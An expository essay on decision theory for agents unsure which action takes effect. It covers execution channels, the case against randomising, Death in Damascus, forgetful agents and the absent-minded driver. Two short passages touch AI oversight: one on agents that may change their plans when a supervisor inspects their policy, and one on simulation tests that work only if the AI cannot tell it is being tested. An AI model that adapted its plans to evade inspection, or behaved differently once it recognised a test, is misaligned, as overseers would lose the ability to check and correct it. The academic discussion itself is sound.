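# Acting Rationally Without Knowing Which of One's Actions Takes Effect

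## What it means not to know which action takes effect

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In most textbook problems, the action the agent picks is the one that takes effect, and the agent is uncertain only about how the world will respond. But an agent can also be uncertain about which action will take effect. Suppose a panel has two levers. The left lever is labeled as opening the left gate, which has $10 behind it, and the right lever as opening the right gate, which has $2. Someone may have crossed the wires behind the panel, in which case each lever opens the other gate. If so, an agent that pulls the left lever to get the $10 will get $2 instead.

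An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its *intended action* is the one it chooses or commands, and the *executed action* is the one that takes effect. Yoon and Kim (2026) make the same distinction between "commanded" and "executed" actions in *Finite Reliability Representations*, a study of how finely a controller with noisy sensors and motors needs to track its situation. They link the two by an *execution channel*, a table written G(executed | intended) that gives the probability of each executed action for each intended one. If the chance of crossed wires is one in ten, intending left opens the left gate with probability 0.9 and the right gate with probability 0.1, and intending right does the reverse.

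Yoon and Kim also measure how much difference a command still makes after it passes through the channel. For two actions and a swap probability α of at most one half, the measure is 1 − 2α. A panel with no faults scores 1, the panel above scores 0.8, and a panel that swaps half the time scores 0, so it doesn't matter which lever the agent pulls.

Comparing the levers requires a *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is for the agent, and an *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarises expected utility theory as the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Counting a dollar as one unit, the left lever is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and the right lever 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. These are the values of intended actions, because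 the agent can choose only among those. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do based on what the agent has observed. "Pull left unless the warning light is on" is a deterministic policy, and "pull left with probability 0.7" is a randomised one.

Now suppose the agent pulls several times, the wiring stays fixed, and the money falls into a box that the agent may open only at the end. Suppose also that the right gate squeaks on four openings out of five and the left gate on one out of five. The agent pulls left and hears a squeak. Before the pull, the joint probability of crossed wires and a squeak was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and that of straight wires and a squeak was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The squeak therefore raises the probability of crossed wires from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. This is part of the agent's *posterior*, its probabilities over hypotheses after taking the evidence into account.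 If the agent pulls left again and hears another squeak, the probability rises to about 0.64, and the right lever becomes the better bet. The squeak is *feedback*, meaning anything the agent observes after acting that depends on which action took effect or on how good it was.

*Regret* is the shortfall from what the best action or policy would have earned. If the wires were crossed, two pulls on the left lever earned $4 when $20 was available, a regret of $16. The amount of regret depends on what the learner is compared with. Suppose that, instead of having one fixed fault, the panel crosses its wires independently on each pull with probability 0.1. Then no policy beats pulling left every time, but that policy still earns an average of 80 cents a pull less than opening the left gate every time would. *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* (Hanna, Karakas and colleagues, 2024) uses the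 stricter comparison, with the best action taking effect every time. Its learner sends instructions to a distant machine over an unreliable link, and regret depends on what the machine did, so a correct instruction that gets lost still counts against the learner.

### Where the gap comes from

Crossed wires are one of at least four ways that a result can differ from what the agent intended, and the right response to one may not be right for another.

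Execution may be noisy, as when a hand slips or a motor jams. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed deliberately adding this kind of noise to a collection of Atari games used to test learning programs. With "sticky actions", there is a fixed chance at each step, 25% in the paper's experiments, that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. On the game Asterix, this cut the average score of the Brute, a program that searched for good sequences of button presses and replayed them, from 6,909 to 308. The average score of DQN, a neural network that reacts to what is on the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Noisy execution can therefore do great harm to an agent whose plan assumes its actions will be carried out, but little to one that keeps checking where it has ended up.

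Something outside the agent may also overwrite its action, as when a supervisor takes the wheel of a self-driving car that is about to leave the road. Langlois and Everitt (2021) study learning programs in this position in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They let the executed action depend on the agent's whole policy, not only its current action. This covers a supervisor who inspects a program and allows it to proceed only if satisfied. Unlike noise, such as a slipping hand, a supervisor may respond to the agent's plans, and the agent may then have reason to change them.

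A different problem arises when the agent faces several decision points that it cannot tell apart. The standard example is an absent-minded driver who passes two junctions that look the same to him and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) gives the usual payoffs as 0 for leaving at the first junction, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. The driver has full control of the car, but he does not know whether turning off now will earn him 4 or 0. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms. Decision points that look the same to the agent form an *information set*, and an agent that has forgotten something it once knew has *imperfect recall*. One of the paper's applications is testing AI systems in simulation, which works only if the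 system cannot tell whether it is in the simulation or the real world.

Finally, the agent may produce several outputs, only one of which takes effect. In best-of-N sampling, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, a language model independently draws N answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. If N is 16, the user never sees fifteen of the answers, and the model can't tell while writing an answer whether it is the one the user will get.

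### Not knowing yet and never finding out

In all four cases the agent is uncertain before it acts, but it may or may not learn afterwards what happened. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, describes the two extremes. An agent with noisy motors and perfect sensors sees at once what each movement did and can correct for it on the next. An agent with noisy motors and no sensors may be just as unsure before it moves, but it gets no useful feedback. It therefore has no use for a policy that reacts, and a fixed list of actions drawn up in advance is as good as any other plan.

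Many of the interesting cases lie between these extremes. The learner that Hanna and colleagues describe might be directing drones over a radio link. When an instruction gets lost, the drone carries on with the last one it received. The learner observes the results through cameras and other sensors but isn't told which instructions arrived. In one short example, the learner calls for actions 1, 3, 2, 4, 2 and the machine performs 1, 3, 3, 3, 2. A learner that assumes every instruction was carried out will credit the third result to action 2 and the fourth to action 4, although action 3 produced both. Since different actions tend to bring different rewards, the learner has some evidence of which actions were performed, but it must infer this from the rewards.

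Sometimes the agent's own choices decide whether it gets any evidence. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, study problems in which the agent sees a signal after each action but never its loss. For example, a question-answering service can either pass on the answer of a weak, cheap language model or pay for the answer of a strong one. If it passes on the weak answer, it sees the same signal whether that answer was right or wrong. It finds out whether the two models agree only if it pays for the strong one. A service that always passes on the weak answer will therefore never learn how often that answer is wrong, even though it could have. The service knows which action it took but not how good that action was. An agent that doesn't know which of its actions takes effect can also miss available evidence because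 of what it chooses to do.

An agent cannot find out *even in principle* which action takes effect if every observation it could ever make, under any policy open to it, is equally probable whichever action does. By Bayes's rule, the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. That ratio is always 1 here, so the agent's odds never change. The lever-puller would be in this position if the gates were silent and the money went to an account whose statements it would never see. After a thousand pulls, its probability for crossed wires would still be 0.1, and neither longer experience nor a faster computer would help. An electrician could settle the question in a minute, but "in principle" refers only to the evidence this agent can get, which does not include the electrician's findings.

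Each pull still adds either $10 or $2 to the account, so utility depends on the executed action even though the evidence does not. If utility did not depend on it either, the agent's ignorance would be harmless. Balagopalan and colleagues, following earlier work, call a problem "hopeless" when the feedback is too poor to support meaningful learning. In such problems, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But the agent can still have a sensible choice. The lever-puller who will never see a statement still has its one-in-ten estimate, which makes the left lever worth 9.2 and the right lever 2.8, the same as before.

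### Acting on a world from outside it, and from within

So far, the agent has been separate from the wiring behind the panel. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters to show how much this separation assumes. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so she has no such function to give inputs to. Which action she takes is another fact about the world, like the others she is reasoning about.

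Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

A faulty controller is not much of a problem for Alexei. If the buttons sometimes cross, he can treat the fault as part of the game, which is then a function of the presses he intends. Yoon and Kim do the same thing formally when they average rewards and consequences over the actions that might result from each command, so that the ordinary theory applies to the commands. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that plans over all computable environments, is like Alexei in this respect. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as believing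 that its policy is fixed and that nothing that happens in the environment can change it.

Emmy may have no such way out. Something could change her action at any point between her thinking and her hand, or during the thinking itself. A blow to the head, or a power cut halfway through a calculation if she is a machine, alters what she intends as well as what she does, so there may be no clear point at which her intention is complete and the executed action begins. She cannot list all these possibilities either. In *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of her world would have to include a fully detailed model of her, which would be as big as she is. There may also be copies of her. If two robots with the same history run the same program, it is unclear whether either should reason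 as though its decision moved one body or both.

One response, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), is to design agents that predict their own actions together with what they will observe. These agents start out uncertain about themselves as well as their surroundings.

Strictly speaking, every real agent is an Emmy, but the outside view is still a good approximation wherever the boundary holds. A chess program runs on a physical computer, but no ordinary move on the board gives access to that computer's memory, so its programmers lose nothing by modelling it as Alexei. The approximation gets worse as the agent's surroundings gain access to the machinery that makes its choices.

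An agent in this position must answer two questions, whether it is outside its world or inside it. The first is what to choose when the action it chooses may not be the one that takes effect. The second is whether to settle on one action at all or leave the choice partly to chance. It could do the latter by tossing a coin or by using a method such as posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

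## Why expected utility gives no reason to flip a coin (from 1954)

In the theory of choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an agent never gains by tossing a coin to decide between two actions. Savage's agent has a set of possible actions and a *prior*, which is the probability it gives to each possible state of the world before any evidence arrives. It also has a utility for each pairing of an action with a state, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. The expected utility of a coin toss is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions it can lead to, so it is never higher than that of the best of those actions.

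Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, considers a driver who comes to a stop sign at an empty crossing. If the driver stops, he loses 1.1 units of utility in fuel, time and wear on the brakes. If he drives through, he loses nothing unless a patrol officer is watching, which has a probability of 0.1, and then he loses 20 to the fine. The expected loss from driving through is therefore 2, and the driver should stop. Tossing a fair coin would give an expected loss of 1.55, and tossing a coin weighted to land on "stop" nine times in ten would give 1.19. Both are better than driving through but worse than stopping.

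In general, let δ(a) be the probability that a randomised policy gives to action a, let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let U(a, s) be the utility of doing a in s. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of simply doing a. The second step only changes the order of the sums. Since the weights δ(a) add up to 1 and none is negative, EU(δ) cannot exceed the largest EU(a). It equals the largest only if every action the policy might pick is tied for best. In a tie the agent may toss a coin, but it may equally well take the first option on the list.

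Expected utility is linear in the policy, so a mixture's value is the weighted average of the values of its ingredients. Icard points out that the argument still holds under a slightly weaker condition called convexity, which requires only that a mixture is never worth more than that average. So anyone who wants to show that randomising can be strictly better has to value policies in a non-convex way.

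The argument also applies where people commonly randomise. Suppose you are playing rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and you think your opponent will play rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Playing paper then has an expected score of 0.1 a round, while choosing evenly among the three has an expected score of 0. Or suppose an experimenter must give a treatment to two of four patients. Two of the four have a certain trait, and the experimenter is certain that nothing else could distort the result. Four of the six possible allocations put one patient with the trait in each group. Picking at random from all six would put both in the same group a third of the time, so the experimenter should pick one of the four balanced allocations.

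An agent making a series of choices should compare whole policies. A diner who expects to visit a restaurant many times has a reason to try unfamiliar dishes early on, since a good one can be ordered again. This favors a policy that includes some exploring. But if the diner could work out every sequence of orders and how each might turn out, some fixed plan for what to order after each experience would do at least as well as any plan that uses coin tosses.

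### Adding a faulty channel

The same reasoning survives when an execution channel G stands between the intended action a and the executed action ã. The value of intending a is then

V(a) = Σ G(ã | a) EU(ã),

with the sum running over the actions that might be executed. If the agent randomises over its intentions, the value of its policy is Σₐ δ(a) V(a). This is linear in δ, as before, so some deterministic choice is still optimal. The channel already makes the executed action random. Adding a coin only averages over the commands before the channel averages over the executions.

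If two actions are worth 10 and 6, and the channel swaps them with probability e, then intending the first has an expected value of 10(1 − e) + 6e, or 10 − 4e, and intending the second has an expected value of 6 + 4e.

| Swap probability e | Intend the 10 | Intend the 6 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
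| 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The gap between the two commands is 4(1 − 2e). It shrinks as e rises, reaches zero at e = 0.5 and is negative above that, where the agent should intend the worse action in order to get the better one. One of the commands is always worth at least as much as the coin flip. The coin flip is equally good only at e = 0.5, where it makes no difference what the agent does.

The coin's one attraction is that it is worth 8.0 whatever e is. An agent that has no idea how faulty the channel is might like that guarantee, and some rules for choosing without a prior recommend the coin. But an agent with probabilities for e has no reason to prefer it. Suppose e is either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability. Intending the better action is worth 9.6 if e is 0.1 and 7.2 if e is 0.7, for an average of 8.4. Intending the worse one is worth 6.4 or 8.8, for an average of 7.6. Because V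 is linear in the channel as well as in the policy, these averages equal the values at e = 0.4, the mean of the two possibilities, and the spread around that mean doesn't matter for a single choice.

The spread would matter if the agent could test the channel first. If it knew e, it would intend the better action when e is 0.1 and get 9.6, and intend the worse one when e is 0.7 and get 8.8. These average 9.2, so the test is worth up to 0.8.

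Yoon and Kim prove that passing a channel's output through a second faulty channel can never move two commands further apart. The distance between two commands is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each executed action. For a swap with probability e up to one half, this distance is 1 − 2e. The theorem holds because the second channel may change the action it receives, but treats that action the same way whichever command led to it. With a swap probability of 0.2 followed by another of 0.1, the distance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the gap in the example falls from 4 to 1.92.

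Yoon and Kim warn that more noise does not always make the choice of command matter less, because a change in the channel also changes the rewards and, in a longer problem, what happens next and what the agent observes. This can happen even with a single choice. Suppose two levers open different gates with $10 behind each, so it doesn't matter which one the agent pulls. If a new fault makes the second lever open a gate with nothing behind it, the choice is worth $10, although the commands are no further apart on Yoon and Kim's measure. The difference in value between two commands is at most their distance on this measure multiplied by the difference in value between the best and worst executed actions.

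### When the world responds to the policy

The argument assumes that the agent has a prior, that thinking uses no resources, and that the agent can remember enough to carry out whichever policy it picks. A forgetful agent may be unable to follow the best deterministic policy. The argument also assumes that neither the world nor the channel responds to the agent's policy. If a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to let the agent's actions through, as in Langlois and Everitt's models, then G depends on δ. The formula for the policy's value then contains δ twice, so the value may no longer be linear in δ.

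Suppose you are playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who will learn the probabilities you have settled on, but not the move you will draw, and will then choose the best reply. If you always play the same move, you lose every round and score −1. If you mix rock and paper evenly, your opponent plays paper and you score −0.5 on average. If you mix all three evenly, every reply does equally well and you score 0 on average, which is better than you can do with any single move. Icard sets such cases aside because the benefit of randomising is built into the problem, but they also arise outside games. If a regulator rejects every trial that did not allocate patients at random, a drug company has an excellent reason to randomise, even if it would learn more from a design it had chosen deliberately.

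A more disputed example involves an opponent who predicts the agent instead of learning its policy. *Death in Damascus* retells a story in which a man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had an appointment with him all along. In the version that decision theorists discuss, Death has predicted which city the man will choose and is waiting there. Whichever city the man decides on, his decision is strong evidence that Death is there, so he will wish he had chosen the other.

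In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed added the option of paying a small fee to let a coin toss decide where the man goes. Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and call the fee d. Choosing either city outright means almost certain death, so it is worth about 0. The coin gives him an even chance of survival, so it is worth 5 − d. The linearity argument fails here because the coin's value is not the average of the two outright choices, which is about 0. Going to Aleppo because the coin came up heads has a different expected outcome from choosing to go there, since Death can predict only the choice.

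The man is paying not to know which action he will take, because Death can know anything he knows about it. A faulty channel would give him some of the same protection for free. If his camel wandered to the wrong city one time in five, and Death could not foresee when, a man firmly set on Aleppo would survive one time in five. This noise, which cost the lever-puller money, is worth 2 units of utility to him.

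Whether he should pay for the coin depends on the theory of choice. *Evidential decision theory* ranks options by how things are likely to turn out given that the agent takes them, and it recommends the coin. *Causal decision theory* ranks options by what they would bring about, given the agent's present opinion about matters the agent can't influence, such as where Death already is. If the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, then going to either one gives him an even chance of survival, and so does flipping the coin. But the coin costs d, so on causal decision theory he seems to have no reason to pay for it. Ahmed took this as a counterexample to the theory.

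Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, replies that this overlooks how the man's beliefs change as he deliberates. If he starts leaning towards Damascus, he should become more confident that Death is there, and then Aleppo looks better. His deliberation can settle only when he is exactly undecided, and something other than reasoning must then determine where he goes. So it matters whether Death can predict that tie-break as accurately as the coin toss. On a first analysis, the average results are as follows.

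| What Death can predict | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row favours Ahmed, and Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends indecision there. A man who knows that Death has predicted his tie-break is certain to die if he stays undecided, so any definite choice looks better. But if he is sure he will toss the coin, going straight to one of the cities looks slightly better, because it saves the fee. So no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds this awkward, though less so than it first appears. Tossing the coin would be less obviously rational if the man had to give up his arms to do it. Schwarz suggests that the theory may have nothing to recommend here, or may need an extra rule for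 ranking unstable options. By the measure he considers, tossing the coin would then rank highest.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory against Ahmed's example. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, think the example exposes a real gap in the theory, and use it to motivate *functional decision theory*. On that theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave one output or another, including in the predictor's model of the agent. These disagreements are about how to evaluate options when there is a predictor. For the driver at the stop sign, or an agent whose wiring does not depend on its plans, the theories agree that the coin gains nothing.

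### Is randomness ever more than a convenience?

Computer scientists nevertheless often improve their programs by adding randomness. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, an influential defender of Bayesian methods, held that for every randomised way of doing something there is a nonrandomised way that does better but takes more thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, agreed. His November 2008 post *Worse Than Random* argues that if adding randomness improves a system, some part of the system must have been doing worse than chance, and that someone who can see this ought to be able to build a better system without the randomness. Suppose you have twenty keys, one of which opens a door, and you keep trying the same wrong key. Picking a key at random each time would open the door after twenty tries on average, but going through the keys in order would take about half that.

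Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, tests the principle on a case that looks like a counterexample. A program makes a series of yes-or-no predictions with the help of n advisers. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves the weight of each adviser who gets a prediction wrong. The deterministic version gives the answer with more weight behind it. If the best adviser makes m mistakes, this version makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n). The randomised version gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 advisers, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limits are about 34 and 19.

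The randomised program has the better worst-case limit, but it can be less accurate. If three quarters of the weight is behind "yes", and "yes" is right three times in four, the deterministic program is right 75% of the time. The randomised one is right only 62.5% of the time, because it answers "no" a quarter of the time despite the greater weight behind "yes". Yudkowsky explains that both limits describe the worst possible sequence of questions. To reach the deterministic program's limit, someone would have to arrange the questions with full knowledge of its weights, so that it errs whenever slightly more than half the weight is wrong and learns as little as possible from each error. The proof for the randomised program lets the questions depend on everything except its random numbers. If the questions could depend on those numbers too, the better limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky therefore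 predicted that the deterministic program would do better on most real problems, where nobody uses its weights to choose the questions.

Yudkowsky accepted that randomising makes sense in cryptography and in rock-paper-scissors against a cleverer opponent who knows your method. He thought it works in these cases by making the opponent's intelligence useless, without making you any more intelligent.

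The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, and *Can noise have power* (Muehlhauser, 2014) reprinted their exchange for further discussion. One problem raised there is to decide whether a third or two thirds of the bits in a string of n bits are ones. A deterministic program may have to read 2n/3 + 1 bits to be certain. A program that samples bits at random can be almost certain after reading a small number, however long the string is. A commenter worked through the smallest case, with three bits. A program that reads one bit at random and guesses accordingly is right two thirds of the time. A program that always reads the first bit can be wrong every time if an opponent who knows this arranges the string.

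Aaronson and Yudkowsky agreed on the mathematics. Aaronson pointed out that if you fix a probability distribution over the inputs, randomness provably never helps, for the same reason as in Savage's theory. If the order of the bits is random, for instance, reading the first few is as good as sampling. They disagreed about which environments deserve attention and what to call them. Computer scientists use "worst case" for an opponent who knows the program but not its random bits. Yudkowsky thought the phrase was misleading and wanted to replace it with a description of that opponent.

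Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied in June 2014 that the dispute was about more than words. He accepted the linearity argument, but thought that it showed the limits of reasoning from a prior. He argued that randomising at rock-paper-scissors helps against anyone who plays better than you, not just a superintelligence. He also noted that people who write software for others cannot know which inputs it will receive, and that a program that works only if its inputs follow a certain distribution passes that requirement on to every program that relies on it. Such programmers can reasonably want a guarantee that holds for any input, and randomising may be the easiest way to get one.

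Another of Steinhardt's examples is a sale. You own an item worth $800 to you and $1,000 to me, but I have only $500. If I pay you $450 for a 50% chance of getting it, we each gain $50 on average. The linearity argument still holds for each of us separately, because each of us would prefer one of the lottery's two outcomes to the lottery itself. I would rather pay $450 and get the item for certain, and you would rather take the $450 and keep the item. The lottery is useful because neither of us would agree to the outcome the other prefers.

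### Running out of time to think

Jaynes concedes in his principle that the better nonrandomised method "requires more thinking", as Icard quotes him, and an agent may have no time for that. The first of Icard's two rationales for randomising is that an agent with no further opportunity to think should take the best-looking option it has found, even if that option involves randomising. He calls this banal but unassailable. The agent may be quite sure that another hour's thought would give it a sensible prior and a deterministic choice that does better, and so have reason to want the hour, but it still has no reason to reject the best option it has now.

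The agent with the swapped actions could be in this position. It needs an estimate of e to work out the values of its two commands, but it can tell without an estimate that a fair coin is worth 8.0. If it has to act before it can form any opinion about the channel, it might reasonably flip the coin. Once it has even a rough estimate, Savage's argument applies again, and one of the commands is at least as good as the coin.

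Icard's own example is a footballer about to take a penalty. The kicker wants to shoot to the side that the goalkeeper leaves open, and each tries to guess what the other will guess. Choosing a side at random guarantees the kicker an even chance of picking the open side, and he has no time to find a strategy that would reliably do better. But if he has noticed that this goalkeeper usually dives left, he should shoot right.

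People seem to treat randomising as a fallback of this kind. Icard describes a 1992 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people played a competitive game for money. People who are simply asked to produce random sequences tend to do it badly, for example by avoiding long runs of the same move, but the players in this experiment produced sequences that passed fairly strict statistical tests. A few players instead used simple deterministic patterns and did as well as random play or better, apparently because some had spotted a regularity in their opponents' moves. Others who departed from random play did worse than they would have by playing randomly.

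## Forgetful and duplicated deciders who gain by randomising (1957 to 2026)

The argument against flipping a coin can fail for forgetful agents, because some of them can't carry out any good deterministic policy. These agents can do better by flipping a coin, even if they have an accurate prior and all the time they need to think.

An agent with several decisions to make can randomise in two ways. With a *mixed strategy*, it draws one complete deterministic plan at the start and follows it. With a *behavioural strategy*, it randomises separately at each decision. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for an agent with perfect recall. For example, if an agent tosses a fair coin on Monday and again on Tuesday to choose between two levers, each of the four sequences has a probability of one in four. Drawing one of the four plans at random on Monday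 would give the same probabilities. A mixed strategy is worth the average of its plans, so the best of those plans is worth at least as much as the daily coin tosses.

*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) points out that the equivalence fails under imperfect recall. Suppose the agent can't tell on either day whether it is Monday or Tuesday. It then has only two deterministic plans, "always left" and "always right", and no mixture of them produces left followed by right. Tossing a coin afresh each day produces that sequence a quarter of the time. If only that sequence has a positive payoff, the agent does better by tossing the coin than by following any deterministic plan.

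Only some kinds of forgetting make randomising useful. Suppose you hide a key in the evening, either in a drawer or on a shelf, and by morning you have forgotten which you chose. You can still plan to hide it in the drawer and look there, and randomising won't improve on that plan. The mathematician J. R. Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can be strictly better only if the agent can face the same information set twice in one run of events. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this condition *absentmindedness* and give a short proof of Isbell's result.

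If no path takes the agent through the same information set more than once, then the value of its policy, with its choices elsewhere held fixed, is a weighted average over the actions available at any one information set. The agent can therefore switch from randomising to the best of those actions without losing anything, and repeat this at each information set until its policy is deterministic. But suppose some path takes the agent through the same information set twice, with a different action each time, and only the outcome at the end of that path is worth 1, while all others are worth 0. No deterministic policy can reach that outcome, but any policy that gives every action some probability will sometimes reach it.

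Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, express this algebraically. The probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, so the policy's expected utility is a polynomial in those probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent might make before an ending. Probabilities from the same information set multiply each other only if the agent can pass through that set more than once. Without such products, expected utility is linear in the probabilities for each information set, so it has a maximum where one choice has probability 1.

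### Agents that cannot keep count

Any agent with a finite memory will become absentminded if it gets enough data. Icard illustrates this with a result that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover published in the early 1970s. A machine watches repeated flips of one of two equally likely coins and must keep guessing which coin it is. One coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The machine has only two internal states, one for each guess, so it can remember only its current guess.

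The best deterministic machine starts by guessing the 99% coin and switches permanently to the 90% coin the first time it sees tails. After 100 flips it is right about 68% of the time. But the 99% coin also lands tails eventually, and the machine's guess is then wrong for good. Its accuracy therefore falls to 57% after 200 flips and to barely better than chance after 500.

The best randomising machine also switches to guessing the 90% coin after tails, but while it is making that guess, it has about a 3% chance of switching back after each head. With the 99% coin, it leaves the correct guess on one flip in a hundred and returns to it on about one in thirty, so it is right about 77% of the time. With the 90% coin, it moves to the correct guess on one flip in ten and leaves it on about one in thirty-three, which gives about the same accuracy. This accuracy holds however many flips it sees.

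No mixture of deterministic two-state machines can match this, because each of them performs close to chance after 500 flips. Hellman and Cover proved that this machine is the best with two states, so the only way to improve on it is to add memory. A machine with enough memory to count the tails would almost always identify the coin after 500 flips, because one coin would give about 5 tails and the other about 50.

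Icard's second example returns to the driver at the stop sign, who now has 35 signs ahead of him. Driving through any of them still costs 2 on average in fines. But the wear on the car compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. One stop costs 1.1, as before, while 35 stops cost 28.1. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through any three, but to follow it the driver has to remember how many signs he has driven through. If he can't remember his past actions, he can still drive through each sign with a probability of 0.1. His expected loss is then 27.4, of which 20.4 (1.09 to the power 35) is for wear and 7 is for fines.

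| Policy | Needs memory? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs, drive through 3 | Yes | 27.1 |
| Drive through each sign with probability 0.1 | No | 27.4 |
| Always stop | No | 28.1 |
| Never stop | No | 71.0 |

Tossing the coin recovers about 70% of what the driver loses by being forgetful. This helps only because the cost of one more stop depends on how many he has already made. If every stop cost 1.1, the total would be a sum over the signs, and the forgetful driver should stop at all of them.

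Icard adds an example from data processing that seems to rest on a different principle. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different customers came in during a year, without keeping a list. A good method is to pick a random function from customers' identities to numbers between 0 and 1, keep only the smallest number seen so far, and estimate the total as 1 divided by that number. No deterministic method with so little memory gives a reasonable answer for every possible sequence of customers. This method draws its function once, at the start, so it is a mixed strategy. An owner with a prior over sequences of customers could find a fixed function that did at least as well on average. The random draw protects against an unlucky or hostile sequence, as in the exchange between Aaronson and Yudkowsky, rather than making up for absentmindedness.

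Animals may respond to the limits of memory in a similar way. Icard describes a 1993 experiment in which Armando Machado let pigeons peck a left or a right key, and gave them food more often the more evenly their pecks covered all the sequences of a given length. The pigeons learned the best pattern for sequences of length one, which is to alternate, and for length two, which is left, left, right, right. The best pattern for length three takes eight pecks before it repeats, and none of the pigeons found it. Almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance. Their memory may have been too short for the pattern, but an eight-peck pattern is also hard to discover, and the experiment can't show which of these prevented them from learning it.

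### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver can benefit from tossing a coin with only two decisions to make. He is driving home from a bar, and his payoffs are the usual 0 for leaving at the first junction, 4 for leaving at the second, which takes him home, and 1 for driving past both, which takes him to a motel. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues, so no deterministic policy takes him home.

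Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He reaches the motel with probability p² and his home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin gives 1.25. But the driver must toss again at the second junction. If he tossed once in the bar and wrote the result on his hand, he would be choosing between the two deterministic policies, and his expected payoff could not exceed 1.

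A driver who remembered the first junction would get 4, so the coin recovers only a small part of what he loses by forgetting. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, study this loss in general and find that it has no upper limit. A road with more junctions illustrates one reason. Suppose the driver lives at the seventeenth junction and gets 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise. With perfect recall he would always get home. Without it, he can get home only by using a coin, and his best policy, continuing with probability 16/17 at each junction, gets him there about 2% of the time.

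### Thinking again at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what happens when the driver reconsiders his plan on the road than in the value of the coin. Suppose first that he has no coin and has planned to continue. When he comes to a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 2, while continuing will earn him 1, so he wants to change his plan. But he knew when he left the bar that he would come to a junction, and neither his information nor his preferences have changed.

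The puzzle remains if he has a coin. Suppose he left the bar planning to continue with probability 2/3. On average he reaches the second junction twice for every three times he reaches the first, so when he is at a junction it seems reasonable to give a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. He now considers continuing with some other probability q for the rest of the trip. This is worth 4q − 3q² if he is at the first junction and 4 − 3q if he is at the second. The weighted average is

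0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²,

which is highest at q = 1/3. It equals 1.8 there, compared with 1.6 at his original 2/3.

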